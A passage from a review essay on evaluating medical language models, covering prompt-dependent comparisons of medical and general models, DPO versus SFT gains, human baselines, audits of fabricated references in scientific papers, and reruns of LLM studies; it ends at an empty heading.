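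Those figures combine two shortcuts. The tables in the 2024 paper make it possible to separate them, because they also give results for one-sided prompts with the significance test still in place. Converted from percentages into numbers of comparisons on medical knowledge, they come to this:

| Setting | Prompt | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, six models | Chosen for each model | 5 | 43 | 30 |
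| Zero-shot, six models | Chosen for the medical model only | 29 | 38 | 11 |
| Three examples, seven models | Chosen for each model | 11 | 44 | 34 |
| Three examples, seven models | Chosen for the medical model only | 21 | 57 | 11 |

The one-sided prompt alone raised the share of wins from 6% to 37% in zero-shot tests and from 12% to 24% with three examples. It also removed about two thirds of the losses. The rest of the rise to 74% came from treating every difference, however small, as real. For Clinical-Camel, a 70-billion-parameter model, the one-sided prompt changed the result from no wins and four losses to six wins and no losses.

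The changes to the prompts were tiny. On one set of questions, Clinical-Camel did best when "Question" had asterisks around it and an equals sign after it, while the general model did best with three hash marks and a colon.

Giving each model its own prompt is fairer but imperfect. With three examples, BioMistral won six of 13 comparisons when each model had its own prompt, but none when the general model used BioMistral's prompt. The search had evidently missed a prompt that suited the general model better, so part of the lead of even the most successful medical model in the study may come from the prompt's wording. Readers of other papers should check who wrote the competing model's prompt and whether anyone tried to improve it.

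### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer medical models compare better with the general models they were built from. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them and their base models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tests. Twelve scored 4% to 19% higher than their base models. The other scored 20% lower, apparently because of irregularities in its published weights.

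The percentages are relative. The largest is for BioMed-R1-8B, whose average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 61.3%, or just under ten percentage points. That is still much more than Jeong and colleagues found, but the training was different. Many of the newer models were trained on worked medical reasoning or with reinforcement learning, while most of the earlier ones had further training on PubMed text. Ren and colleagues also used one protocol for all the models, and their results table has no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller gains might disappear under a stricter comparison.

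A model's average can also rise while its score on one test falls. On the one Chinese-language test, nine of the 13 medical models scored below the general model they came from. AlphaMed-8B gained 15% on average but dropped from 42.5% to 29.4% on this test.

A current general model is the baseline that most changes the conclusions. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba with no medical tuning, averaged 66.0%, more than any of the 13 medically tuned models. A version half its size also beat them all, with 62.5%. Medical training improved most of the 13, but a hospital that wanted the best small model for exam questions should have chosen one without it.

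Studies that compare a single medical model with its general counterpart have mixed results. Keng and Sun (2026) found that a general Llama 3.1 model did better than a medically fine-tuned version on both tests of medical jargon in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. When the models could consult source material, neither experts nor model judges found a significant difference between Google's MedGemma and the general Gemma model. When the models had no source material, model judges rated MedGemma 0.40 points higher. Medical training thus seems to matter less when a model can look things up, as it would in many hospitals.

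The best counterexample is a study of German, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), which reports that models with seven billion parameters improved greatly on German medical tests after training on German medical text. One model family's win rate against a general model with 24 billion parameters rose about 3.5-fold. It makes sense that extra training helps most where a general model has had the least training data. But a 3.5-fold increase could be a rise from 10% to 35%, in which case the smaller model would still lose most of the time. The adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

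Nearly all of this evidence comes from exams. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) notes that most research on adapting models to a field measures success with multiple-choice questions.

### What DPO adds to supervised fine-tuning

None of these comparisons isolates preference tuning. Several of the 13 models in the 2026 comparison had been through it, but they had also been through SFT, and a comparison of the finished model with its starting point credits both at once. Splitting the gain requires a model from the middle of the process:

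$$A_{\text{DPO}} - A_{\text{base}} = (A_{\text{SFT}} - A_{\text{base}}) + (A_{\text{DPO}} - A_{\text{SFT}})$$

where $A$ is the accuracy at each stage. Only the last bracket belongs to DPO.

*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured two small chat models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, at all three stages: base, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after DPO, which reused those answers as the preferred ones and added a rejected answer for each. Because both were already chat models, "base" here means before the team's own training, not before any preference tuning.

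| Task | Test cases | Model | Base | SFT | SFT + DPO | p, DPO vs SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning, accuracy | 410 | Llama | 7% | 28% | 36% | 0.003 |
| | | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | 0.004 |
| Summaries, rating out of 5 | 300 | Llama | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | <0.001 |
| | | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | <0.001 |
| Who should reply to a message, F1 | 200 | Llama | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <0.001 |
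| | | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 | <0.001 |
| Whether a message is urgent, F1 | 200 | Llama | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <0.001 |
| | | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >0.99 |
| Urinary infection or not, F1 | 200 | Llama | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| | | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >0.99 |

Llama gained 29 points on clinical reasoning, 21 from SFT and eight from DPO. A paper that didn't test the SFT model on its own could have credited DPO with all 29. The eight-point gain, about 33 more correct answers out of 410, is the most convincing result in the study because at least two physicians marked every answer against a known solution and agreed on 97% of them.

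The summaries are much weaker evidence. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries, an older Llama model wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 then graded the results. DPO was in effect training the models to write more like GPT-4, which could easily explain a gain of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

One physician decided the right answer for every patient message, so the F1 scores measure agreement with that physician. Mistral's SFT score for choosing who should reply is 0.52 in the paper's abstract but 0.58 in its results, so DPO's gain over SFT is either 0.14 or 0.08.

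DPO did not improve on SFT for urinary infections, where the model had to distinguish patients with symptoms and white cells in the urine from those with white cells alone. Savage and colleagues propose that SFT is enough for simple word associations, while DPO allows deeper comprehension. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation. A simpler one is that the models had almost no errors left to correct, with an F1 of 0.97 or 0.98 after SFT.

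A trivial rule would be a useful baseline on the same task. Half of the cases in the full set were infections, so if the test set had the same split, a program that always answered "infection" would have an F1 of 0.67, better than the untuned Llama model's 0.63. The untuned scores may be low for reasons that have little to do with medicine. On clinical reasoning, the untuned Llama model got only 7%, a third of Mistral's score, though Ren and colleagues measured the same Llama model at 53% on a multiple-choice version of the exam those questions came from. Open questions are harder, but a prompt poorly suited to Llama could also explain much of the gap. Savage and colleagues searched for good training settings but describe no similar search for prompts. This weakens the comparison with the untuned models but leaves the one between SFT and DPO mostly intact.

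The study included no larger general model as a baseline, even though the team used GPT-4 as a judge. It therefore gives a hospital that has already decided to tune a small model some reason to try DPO after SFT, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to tune one.

### Nine versions of DPO

Kim and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested nine versions of DPO on two medical models that read images. The versions differ mainly in what the model learns to reject. In some, GPT-4o inserted false statements into a correct answer. In others, the team kept the text the same and blurred the image with random noise, and some versions combined the two changes. The team also fine-tuned each model with ordinary SFT on the same pool of 10,000 training examples, which provides the baseline that many papers lack.

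On 8,231 questions about medical images, the accuracies were:

| Model | Before tuning | SFT | Nine DPO versions, range | Versions better than SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 38.7% | 41.0% | 39.0–42.0% | 3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 49.1% | 51.9% | 49.6–53.2% | 4 |

All nine versions of DPO improved on the untuned model, so a paper that left out the SFT baseline could have reported that every version succeeded. Most versions were no better than SFT, and only one beat it on both models. The best versions led SFT by 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. These leads slightly overstate DPO's advantage, because the best of nine versions tends to beat a single baseline partly by luck.

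Results for written answers were just as uneven. In 164 image captions, one version raised the share of reference findings that LLaVA-Med included from 9.1% to 12.2%. But in 1,031 chest X-ray reports, it lowered the share from 15.8% to 11.0%, and SFT caused almost the same drop.

DPO did better when two experts judged how badly LLaVA-Med had misread the image in 80 cases. They found severe misreadings in 34 of 40 captions after SFT and in 20 of 40 after the DPO version that used false statements. In the X-ray reports, the numbers were 31 and 23. Minor misreadings became more common, so some of the severe errors had become smaller ones instead of disappearing, which would still be an improvement. The sample is small, but it suggests that DPO can reduce the worst errors without much change in average accuracy.

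Kim and colleagues then built their own preference pairs around four common mistakes, such as confusing left and right. Training on these pairs raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy to 45.6%, 3.6 points above the best of the nine versions and 4.6 above SFT. But this comparison has the same gap they found in other studies. The SFT model was trained on the original examples, not on the correct answers from the new, targeted set, so the gain might come from better-chosen data rather than the preference method. Running SFT on the targeted answers would show whether it does.

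The paper does report a result for a general model, GPT-4.1, which was no longer OpenAI's newest. It answered 58.1% of the image questions correctly, about five percentage points more than any of the tuned models.

### Comparisons with professionals

A model's error rate is hard to judge without a human error rate for comparison. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 84 cases with bacteria in the blood in which 13% of the models' recommendations were harmful or inadequate, about three times the experts' rate of 4%. Readers who saw only the 13% might wrongly assume that doctors do no better.

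Many studies have no human baseline. Of the 31 studies in this review, 12 had no expert comparison and measured models only against each other or against the text of a guideline. That leaves 19, but the same paper elsewhere lists specialists as the comparator in only eight. The 19 may include studies where experts marked the models' answers without giving any of their own, which isn't a human baseline. Human comparisons were also rare in the radiology audit.

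Blinding was missing in 24 of the 31 studies, which matters most in those that have a human group.

The review also reports that models agreed with infectious-disease specialists about half the time on antibiotic treatment. Specialists disagree with each other too, but the comparison lacks a baseline for how often they do. A model that matches a specialist in 51% of cases is close to the practical limit if two specialists would choose the same antibiotic in 55% of cases, but far below it if they would agree in 90%.

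A human baseline can still mislead if the study puts people at a disadvantage they wouldn't have at work. Suppose a team tests a chatbot on 100 questions about drug doses. Doctors answering from memory get 70 right and the chatbot gets 88, so the paper reports that it outperformed doctors by 18 points. At work, those doctors would look up the dose, and with a formulary open they get 95 right. The reported scores are accurate, but they compare the chatbot with doctors working from memory, a situation patients rarely encounter.

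Lack of time, low motivation or the wrong specialty can also weaken a human baseline, and the diabetes specialists' short answers may be an example. Written cases, which 21 of the 31 infectious-disease studies used, put doctors at a less obvious disadvantage. The case writer has already selected the facts that matter, which is much of what a doctor does at the bedside. A model can only work from text like this, but a doctor can normally examine the patient and ask more questions.

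The comparison can also favor the humans. Professors who volunteer for a study and have an hour per case are a tougher standard than a hospital's night-shift staff. The right human baseline is whoever would otherwise do the work, with the time and tools they normally have. Papers should describe who the human participants were and how they worked in enough detail for readers to judge whether the baseline matches normal practice.

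### The fast-moving field

Authors can reasonably argue that they can't compare against every recent model, because new ones appear every few weeks, a study takes months, and a reviewer can always ask for one more comparison. Papers about the older medical models in the comparison by Ren and colleagues could not have included Qwen3-8B, because it didn't exist yet. Researchers could not follow a rule that required them to beat the newest model on the day of publication.

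Most of these baselines are trivial rules or earlier versions of the same model rather than competing models, so they don't go out of date. A trivial rule takes a minute to calculate. A team that tunes a model already has the untuned version, and if it applies DPO after SFT, as is usual, it also has the SFT model and only needs to test it. Even a team that has to train an SFT model for the comparison will spend less time on that than on DPO. Savage and colleagues report that 1,000 steps of SFT took 20 to 50 minutes on a single processor, compared with 50 to 160 minutes for DPO.

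Finding a fair prompt takes more computing time. Jeong and colleagues needed five to 15 minutes per trial on two to four processors. If a trial means one prompt, their full search of 110 took between nine and 28 hours for each model and set of questions, which is a lot for a small hospital team. Their zero-shot search of 11 layouts would have taken one to three hours. A team that can't run even the shorter search can try the same small number of prompts on every model and report how many it tried.

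A baseline score copied from an earlier paper is a poor substitute for running the baseline, because the two papers may have used different judges. Ren and colleagues had two judges score the same answers from one model to 500 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 gave the answers 0.247, and GPT-4.1-mini gave them 0.420. A new model scored by GPT-4.1-mini would therefore seem far better than an old one scored by GPT-4.1, even if their answers were equally good.

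Leaving out the current general model is the easiest omission to defend, because that baseline changes every few months. But that rapid change is also the reason to include it. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, moving from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3-8B raised average accuracy by 14.5 points, while the best medical training raised it by less than ten. Testing one recent general model on the same questions with a decent prompt is enough to show whether the tuned model was worth using at the time. Authors can then date the claim ("better than the general models available in March 2026"), so that later readers know which comparison to repeat.

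The defense doesn't work for human comparisons. Doctors' and lawyers' performance changes much more slowly than that of models, so a careful measurement of how well they do a task will stay useful through many generations of models. It is probably the most expensive baseline to collect, and also the one that other teams could reuse the longest.

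## References to works that do not exist

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, or gives an invented title or author list. An ordinary citation error, such as a wrong year or a misspelled name, still leads to a real work. A team that reuses another team's human baseline has to cite the paper it came from, and few readers check that the paper exists.

A reference that gets a real paper's title wrong can look like a reference to a paper that does not exist. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found 16 papers that cited a real computer vision paper, *AugMix*, under the wrong title. The mistake may have come from the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. They also examined a paper at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. Xu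 and colleagues could not find the cited work in any major database.

### How invented references get into papers

A language model without a search tool predicts likely text instead of looking up references, which are easy to imitate because their format is rigid: a few names, a title in the field's vocabulary, a journal and a year. Xu and colleagues had 13 models generate 375,440 references across 40 areas of computer science. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% were fabricated. The models did worst on recent work, which their training data barely covered. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated 2025.

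Authors can end up with invented references even when they ask a chatbot only to format references or polish text. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the aging brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed ID numbers into formatted references, and most of the dozen or more that it produced matched nothing in public databases. Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot had added a false reference to a commentary while polishing the text. Topaz had checked the references and missed it, but a journal editor noticed.

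Some false references come from databases. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that does not exist, and at least two real papers that cite it. An author who copied that entry could have introduced a fabricated reference without using a chatbot.

Search tools built for academic work are much less likely than chatbots to invent references. They retrieve real papers first, and ordinary code can then check that every citation in the answer matches one of them. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found none that were fabricated. A sample this small is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 3%.

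### Why reviewers miss them

In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Among all 94 respondents, 41.5% copied formatted references into their own papers without checking them. Thorough checking is slow, since a paper may have 50 references. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand.

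A quick check can also make a fabricated reference look real. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS papers. Sixty-six were complete inventions, and 27 mainly mixed real and false details, such as a real title with the wrong authors. About a third had a link or identifier that belonged to another paper. A reviewer who followed it to a real paper might not have noticed that the title was different.

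### Counting fabricated references

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) hold preprints, while PubMed Central holds biomedical journal articles.

The team extracted each reference's title and searched for it in two large academic databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. Most of the others were not fabricated, and many were websites or news articles, or had titles the software had extracted incorrectly. Removing the non-academic sources reduced the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%, and a second search with cleaner titles reduced it to 1.54%. The team then searched for the remaining references on Google Scholar.

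Some real works still remain unmatched after all this, because the databases don't list them or the reference has unusual formatting. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the period before language models as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, and they counted only the later increase as fabrication. They estimated it with a regression, but the basic idea is a subtraction:

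$$h_t = u_t - u_0$$

Here $u_t$ is the unmatched share in month $t$, $u_0$ is the share before language models, and $h_t$ is the estimated share of fabricated references. Suppose 1.0% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.3% are now. Among 50,000 new references, 650 will be unmatched, 500 of them for ordinary reasons, so about 150 are probably fabricated, though the method can't identify which ones.

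These are the estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data:

| Archive | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued after August. Peer review removed few fabricated references. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

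The subtraction assumes that the ordinary unmatched share would have stayed the same without language models. It could have risen for other reasons, such as authors citing more work that databases are slow to list. But the overall unmatched share rose in all four archives, and on arXiv it rose more in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. The method also misses some fabrications. It checks only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passes. A false title can also pass if enough papers have cited it for Google Scholar to list it.

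### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz and four colleagues published a separate audit of PubMed Central as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, they checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 articles. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

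Both audits found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, but their estimates of the scale differ by a factor of about 27. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample averaged 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% means about 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

Much of this gap probably comes from which references each team could examine. The *Lancet* team checked only references with an identifier, such as a PubMed ID, and counted one as fabricated if the identifier led to a different work and the team could not find the title anywhere. This restriction excluded more than 28 million references, probably including many of the invented ones, since a work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. According to Practical Neurology, a medical news outlet, the team estimated how many of the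 references it flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed. The *Lancet* figures are therefore best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is meant to cover all invented references, but it depends on the baseline.

### Rates at AI conferences

Several teams have audited computer science conference papers. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) covered four AI and security conferences in *Phantom References*. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false references, searched NeurIPS papers and published its results in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, a post by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three conferences linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Xu and colleagues covered eight AI and security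 conferences, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covered research on computing education.

| Audit | Papers | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | About 5%, with at least two fabricated references |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1%, with at least one |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 2.6%, with at least one |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight conferences, 2025 | 1.6%, with at least one (includes badly wrong titles) |
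| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS 2026 | 2.3%, with at least one |

The two NeurIPS figures seem to contradict each other, because requiring two fabricated references should give a lower share than requiring one. GPTZero's figure is a minimum, because the company reported finding hundreds of fabricated references but listed 100 that its staff had confirmed, in 53 papers. Russinovich and colleagues counted "likely" fabrications, including real works with substantially wrong author lists. Their figure should be more complete, but may include more false alarms.

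The 295 affected papers that Sakai and colleagues found are also a minimum, because their search concentrated on references that mentioned ACL conferences or arXiv and would have missed most invented journal articles. The number of affected papers they found rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

Not all of these references came from language models. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024, more than half the 2025 rate. One 2022 paper, written before ChatGPT existed, cites a conference paper that is not in the conference's proceedings.

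A faulty audit can report far more fabricated references than there are. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of language model research could not be found. İlter then repeated the audit with the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. None of the 939 references that the first audit had classified as "phantoms" was fabricated. Among other errors, the first audit's software had added stray text to the end of valid identifiers.

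The rates may have changed since these audits. In November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The two largest audits can't confirm this, because their data end in August 2025 and February 2026.

### Can readers trust the rest of the paper?

Some evidence suggests that fabricated references go together with other faults. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated. The team reports this as 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts, though the 0.39% in its main results would make the ratio 5.6. The moderators don't systematically check references, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons.

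Many papers with a fabricated reference may still be sound. An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted. A typical affected paper has one or two false references among dozens of real ones. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points.

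The NeurIPS board similarly told Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". Authors might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. This kind of mistake happened in the *PNAS* case.

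Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, takes a stricter view. In a post quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that if authors clearly did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". The two positions are compatible, because the board was discussing whether a paper's content is true, while Dietterich was discussing whether readers have reason to trust it. A fabricated reference shows that nobody compared the final list with the sources. Authors who skipped that check may have skipped others, such as checking that the numbers in a table match the data.

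The damage a false reference does depends on what it supports. Suppose the invented hospital team cites five papers to show that patients use chatbots, and one of them doesn't exist. The claim still has four sources, and the doctors' ratings are unaffected. But if the missing paper was the team's only evidence that a 0.4-point difference in quality matters to patients, the conclusion is unsupported. Literature reviews are especially vulnerable because the cited studies are their evidence.

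No study appears to have tested whether papers with fabricated references contain more errors in their results. Researchers could test this by running consistency checks, such as GRIM and statcheck, on these papers and on similar papers without fabricated references. Until then, a fabricated reference is a good reason to check a paper's numbers and methods more closely, but not enough to conclude that they are wrong.

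### Penalties

ACL imposed one of the harshest penalties so far. During final checks for its 2026 conference, the organizers found over 100 accepted papers that cited works that don't exist, and rejected them all. Software flagged the references, and senior organizers confirmed each one by hand. The rule applied whether a person or a language model had invented the reference. ACL later required the affected papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

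A few months earlier, Sakai and colleagues had argued against immediate penalties because false entries in Google Scholar can mislead honest authors. They recommended giving authors checking software before submission and asking for corrections when only a few references are wrong. This seems fairer for a single bad reference that a paper doesn't depend on. Their argument is weaker for a paper with ten bad references, because copying from a faulty database is unlikely to produce that many.

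arXiv announced its own penalty in 2026. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output, and fabricated references are one of the examples. After the ban, arXiv will accept their work only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it first. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers and also takes complaints from readers. Not everyone expects this to work, as the title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* suggests.

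Journals have been much slower to act. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles. In November 2025, a pharmaceutical journal published a paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions. The journal still hadn't updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch (*A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference*, 2026). Retraction Watch also reported that a publisher retracted an editorial by an education journal's editors, who could not explain how fake references had got into it (*Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

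### What detection tools can and cannot do

Most detection tools search for each title in several databases and measure how closely it matches the nearest result. Sakai and colleagues used this formula:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and $|s_1|$ and $|s_2|$ are the lengths of the titles. They flagged any reference with a similarity below 0.9. One paper they examined cited a real work as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural" because a database had dropped the last 26 characters of its 86-character title. The similarity is 1 − 26/86, or 0.70, so this method flags a real work as a possible fabrication.

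False alarms like this are common. Only 29% of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues checked by hand were invalid. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabricated reference in 10% of the papers their software flagged, though the figure rose to 77% for papers with at least four suspicious references.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong identifiers and mismatched authors as well as invented works.

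| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues developed, missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. At that rate, an editor would get about 25 false alarms from a list of 50 sound references. Three documents are too few to show how the tools perform on typical papers, and the tools may do better when they can read a reference list directly instead of extracting it from a PDF. Still, nobody should reject a paper because of a flag that no one has checked.

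The tools also miss some fabrications. Nine of İlter's 13 combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and an automated comparison of author names caught only two of the nine. Asking a chat model to check references is not a reliable alternative. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and let them search online. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing, though newer ones may do better.

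Even a perfect reference-checking tool would establish only that a cited work exists. Zhao and colleagues consider real papers cited for claims they don't support more common than invented references, and harder to detect. Readers with limited time should therefore open the few references on which a paper's conclusion depends, check that the title and authors match the citation, and see whether the work supports the claim.

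### Papers on medical and legal language models

None of these audits gives a separate rate for papers on medical or legal language models. The rates for PubMed Central cover all of biomedicine, and the 1.91% for SSRN combines law with the social sciences and humanities. There are individual cases in neighboring fields. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper arguing that biased algorithms worsen inequality in medicine. According to 李 and 梅, the paper's author had used generative AI to find and interpret sources and had not checked the references.

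Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated references where AI writing was more common. Researchers who study language models probably use them more than the average doctor does, which is a reason to expect a higher rate in these papers than in medicine as a whole. But these researchers may also be more aware of the risk. At EMNLP 2025, words such as "preference" and "human" were more typical of the titles of unaffected papers. This is weak evidence about preference tuning research, because it comes from comparing titles at one conference.

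Russinovich and colleagues report that one of their scans cost about four cents per paper. At that price, scanning all 4,609 studies in the review of clinical language models by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues would cost less than $200, plus the time needed to check the flagged references by hand.

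## What happens when studies are rerun

A paper can cite real works, print possible numbers and use fair baselines, and still report a result that nobody else can obtain. Finding out takes a rerun. In the invented hospital study, three doctors scored replies to 100 patient questions from ChatGPT and from physicians. A second team could repeat exactly what the first one did, change the raters or the questions, or change the model:

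| What the second team does | What it learns | What usually gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the same questions, prompts, model version and scoring | Whether the published method gives the published numbers | Withdrawn models, unreported settings, missing code |
| Uses new raters or new questions | Whether the result depended on those three doctors or those 100 questions | Lost rating forms, private patient data |
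| Puts the same questions to a newer model | Whether the conclusion applies to what patients use now | Unpublished questions, or questions that have leaked into training data |

Researchers use the words "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently, so readers have to check what a team repeated. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) notes that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, once swapped its definitions of the two.

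Studies of chat products often can't be rerun exactly. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability*, a study of German medical texts, reports that the model versions it tested are no longer publicly available. *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans* used chat websites, which don't fully reveal the model's weights, its sampling settings or the rules that decide which model answers a question.

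Some kinds of rerun are possible even when the original model is no longer available. If the hospital team archived ChatGPT's replies, new doctors can score them. But if the team also lost the rating form, nobody could tell whether a different score came from different doctors or different instructions.

### Reruns before ChatGPT

The 2021 review covers 34 pairs of papers in which the second paper tried to repeat the first under the same conditions. The systems were language-processing programs from before ChatGPT. Of the 549 scores the second teams tried to reproduce, they failed to get 36, for example because the code didn't work. Of the 513 scores they did get, 77 (15.0%) matched the original exactly. The review reports this as 14.03%, which is the share of all 549 attempts.

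An exact match is a strict standard, and about two fifths of the differences were within 1% of the original score. But about a quarter were larger than 5%. Of the 436 scores that differed, 258 (59.2%) were worse than the original and 178 were better. Belz and colleagues have no firm explanation for why more scores were worse. One likely cause is that researchers try several versions of a system and publish the best result, which is partly luck and so tends to be lower when the study is rerun.

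Whether a rerun succeeded is also a matter of judgment. Four teams repeated the same study of automatic essay scoring and found similarly large deviations, but only one concluded that the attempt had failed.

### Commercial models in software engineering

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun studies from two leading 2024 conferences in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*. They started with 85 papers, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five could be run. The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, with a spending limit of $500 per study. They fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two and could not reproduce the other three.

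Most of the obstacles to rerunning the studies were unrelated to language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 shared no code or data, and another 15 shared too little to be usable. Among the 18 that looked complete, the common problems were missing files and conflicting software versions. Withdrawn models affected five of the 18 and were the only obstacle specific to commercial models.

Some of the differences were large. One study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other programming languages. Angermeir and colleagues reran the experiment 15 times, and the rate never rose above 56%. The original paper hadn't specified which release of GPT-4 it used, so they chose the one from June 2023. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, which could account for part of the gap.

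Another study had found that a new way of writing prompts improved GPT-3.5's summaries of computer code. In the rerun, the new prompts still helped slightly with Java but did worse than ordinary prompts with Python and PHP. The team that did the rerun thinks it may have tested a newer version of GPT-3.5 that needed different prompts. This would be version drift, in which the model behind a product name changes and published results stop applying to it.

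Five studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a mismatch doesn't show that the original result was wrong, since the reruns involved guesses and repairs. Outsiders could not check 64 of the 69 studies at all. Conferences award badges to papers whose code and data have passed a review, but a year later about half of the papers with a "Reusable" badge did not meet its requirements. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, also found that badges don't reliably mean that the code will run.

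### The same question asked twice

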